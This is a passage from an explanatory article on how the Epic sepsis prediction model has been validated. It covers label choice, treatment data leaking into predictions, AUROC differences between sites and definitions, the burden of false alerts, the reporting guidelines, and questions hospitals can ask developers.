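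The model's performance depended on the patients as well as the labels. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

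In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined whether the model's scores added to what doctors already suspected. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and took the model's highest score in each. In 85% of the sepsis cases, before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, a clinician had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The researchers then repeated the evaluation, each time excluding more of the later scores.

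| Scores included | AUROC | Model's sensitivity | Model's PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the Epic model was no better than guessing. This does not prove that it relied entirely on their orders, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell more, by 0.15, which suggests that treatment data had helped it. Part of the drop may also come from using each patient's highest score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while other patients stayed for a median of 86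 hours, so the model probably had more chances to give them a high score.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis to match the international consensus, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). It also replaced the regression formula with a method that combines many decision trees, and let hospitals train the model on their own patients.

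The consensus definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ damage together with a suspected infection. In hospital records, researchers usually count an infection as suspected if a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Epic moved from a billing label to a clinical one, but the new label still depends on what clinicians do, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is labeled negative.

### What the new version achieved

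*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and the new version was better at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. The update was a real improvement by this test, which the first version had failed in Michigan.

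The score at which an alert would catch 60% of cases varied by hospital. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. The 60% also doesn't count patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them because the model's early scores are unreliable until a blood count is available. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the alert would give warning of about 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of cases there.

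All four systems were using the alerts during the study. An alert could lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders could make the patient meet the sepsis definition, so the alert would look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version. That makes a large effect less likely, but the old version had already been sending alerts.

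Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England without showing clinicians the scores. The researchers compared the scores from 198,494 encounters with each of three definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
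|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting to Medicare | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The same set of scores thus produced AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. In the experiments by Reps and colleagues, changing the definition hardly changed the AUROC, but the sepsis definitions differ more than two lists of heart attack codes do. One labels more than twice as many patients as another, and they date the onset differently. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but the AUROC was highest for a different definition.

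A clinician also needs to know which patients an AUROC covers. In this study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and the rest were easy for the model to distinguish from patients who did, which raised the overall AUROC. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a doctor on a ward.

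Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test using only scores from before treatment and report no significant loss of accuracy, although their detailed results varied with the cutoff. Removing scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made little difference, but removing those from after the first lactate order cut the AUROC for Sepsis-3 to 0.75. With the lactate cutoff, another measure of accuracy, which rises when the outcome is more common, went up. This cutoff may therefore have left a smaller group of sicker patients who are harder to tell apart, so the lower AUROC does not necessarily mean that the model reproduces doctors' judgments.

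### False alerts and clinicians' trust

At an alert threshold of 9, the new version flagged 21% of encounters at Mass General Brigham, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That share did not exceed 50% at any threshold. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% might be a reasonable balance between useful alerts and alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when too many alarms are false.

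Evaluating a model per patient understates the burden of false alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version of the sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. But for patients with sepsis, they took this score only from the eight hours before onset, which clinicians cannot identify in advance. When they assessed the scores hour by hour instead, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

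Other hospitals had better results for individual predictions, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours in the study by Wong and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable because the Boston team used Epic's general version without local training and averaged separate results for each hour of the stay.

Hospitals often silence further alerts for a patient after a false one. In the Boston data, silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so silencing alerts can block warnings during the hours when they would matter.

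They also expect that clinicians who get so many false alerts may disengage. This is a plausible inference from the counts, but neither they nor the other teams that evaluated the new version asked clinicians whether they trusted it or what they wanted to know about it. In an older study that Kamran and colleagues cite, patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the first version. This is some indirect evidence about clinicians' behaviour, but they may have ignored the alerts or may already have been treating the patients.

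A published PPV can be higher or lower than the one clinicians experience. If an alert comes an hour after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the study may count it as correct, though the doctor has learned nothing from it. If an alert identifies an early infection that clears before anyone takes a culture, the study counts it as false. The most useful figure for a clinician is the share of alerts for real cases that nobody has begun to treat. In the 2021 Michigan test, which comes close to measuring this, 183 of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert (2.6%) were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

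### Whether a successful trial makes up for poor labels

Some would say that the label is a technical detail if patients do better. Doctors use many treatments without fully understanding how they work, and a model can be useful in the same way. The first Epic model, which used billing labels, offers some support for this view. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, Siwicki reports that a study at MetroHealth in Cleveland found that the model's alerts led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes, without more overtreatment. A model built on an imperfect label can still identify enough sick patients to make its alerts worthwhile, especially if nurses and pharmacists respond quickly.

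Others put label validity first, because clinicians can't interpret a risk score without knowing which outcome it predicts. Singh's criticism of the billing definition is an example of this concern. The same labels can also distort the evidence of benefit. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study that used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. The odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version. But staff who are more alert to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no additional patients survived.

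Suppose a hospital codes 100 patients as having sepsis before the alerts, and 20 of them die. Afterwards it codes 100 equally sick patients, of whom 20 die, and 50 mild cases, of whom 2 die. The odds of death fall by 31%, from 20/80 = 0.25 to 22/128 = 0.17, although the alerts have had no effect on survival.

A trial can avoid this by comparing deaths from any cause among all the patients the model scored, whether or not they have a sepsis code. If such a trial finds a benefit, a similar hospital has good reason to use the same alert in the same way, even if the labels behind it were poor. But the trial does not show that a predicted risk is correct, and its result applies only to the version the researchers tested. When Epic changed its algorithm and its definition of sepsis, the earlier results did not carry over to the new version. Neither of the large 2026 evaluations measured whether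 the new version improves patients' outcomes.

No trial exists for most metastasis models, and one would take years. Researchers would also have to choose which model to test, normally by comparing AUROCs calculated against the labels. Reading a few hundred charts first would take much less work than a trial and could prevent a trial of the wrong model.

### What the guidelines ask about outcomes

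TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. For the outcome, they should define what the model predicts and over what period, explain how and when they assessed it and why they chose it, and state whether they assessed it in the same way across sociodemographic groups. If the assessment required judgement, they should describe the assessors' qualifications. They should also report any steps taken to blind assessors to other information about the patient.

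PROBAST+AI, which followed in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study is biased and whether its results apply to their own patients. Its questions about the outcome include whether the definition was appropriate, whether the researchers applied it to everyone in the same way, and whether it included any of the model's inputs. The first Epic model would raise concern on the last point, because antibiotics were an input and could also set the time of onset.

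A study can report everything on the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still have inaccurate labels. "We counted any code from C77 to C79 as metastasis" is a clear definition, but it does not show how often the codes are right. Both of the large 2026 evaluations of the Epic model followed the checklist. Dutta and colleagues checked their data queries and sepsis definitions by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. If they drew the records from all encounters, only about one of the 35 patients would have met the Sepsis-3 definition. Such a check can catch programming errors but cannot measure label sensitivity.

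### Questions for the developer

Before buying or switching on a model, a hospital should run it silently on its own patients and review some of their charts. It should also ask the developer:

- What exactly makes a patient positive, and which date counts as the date of the event? The answer should be a full list of codes or rules, because "sepsis" and "metastasis" can each mean several things.
- How many charts did someone read to check the labels, how did they choose them, and what label sensitivity and PPV did they find?
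- How many of the positive patients had a diagnosis, a suspicious scan or a treatment order before the prediction date, and what is the AUROC without them?
- Does the model use any treatment, test or code that also helps to define the outcome?
- How did you label patients who died or left the hospital's care, and how much do the results change under a different rule?
- What are the AUROC and calibration among the patients we would use it for, such as people already admitted or those with one type of cancer?
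- Which other illnesses produce high scores?
- At the threshold we would use, how many alerts should our staff expect each day, and how many of them will concern a case that nobody has recognised?
- Has a trial shown that patients benefit from this version, and did it measure the benefit without relying on the codes?
- When we change our coding rules or record software, who will check the labels again, and who can turn the alerts off?
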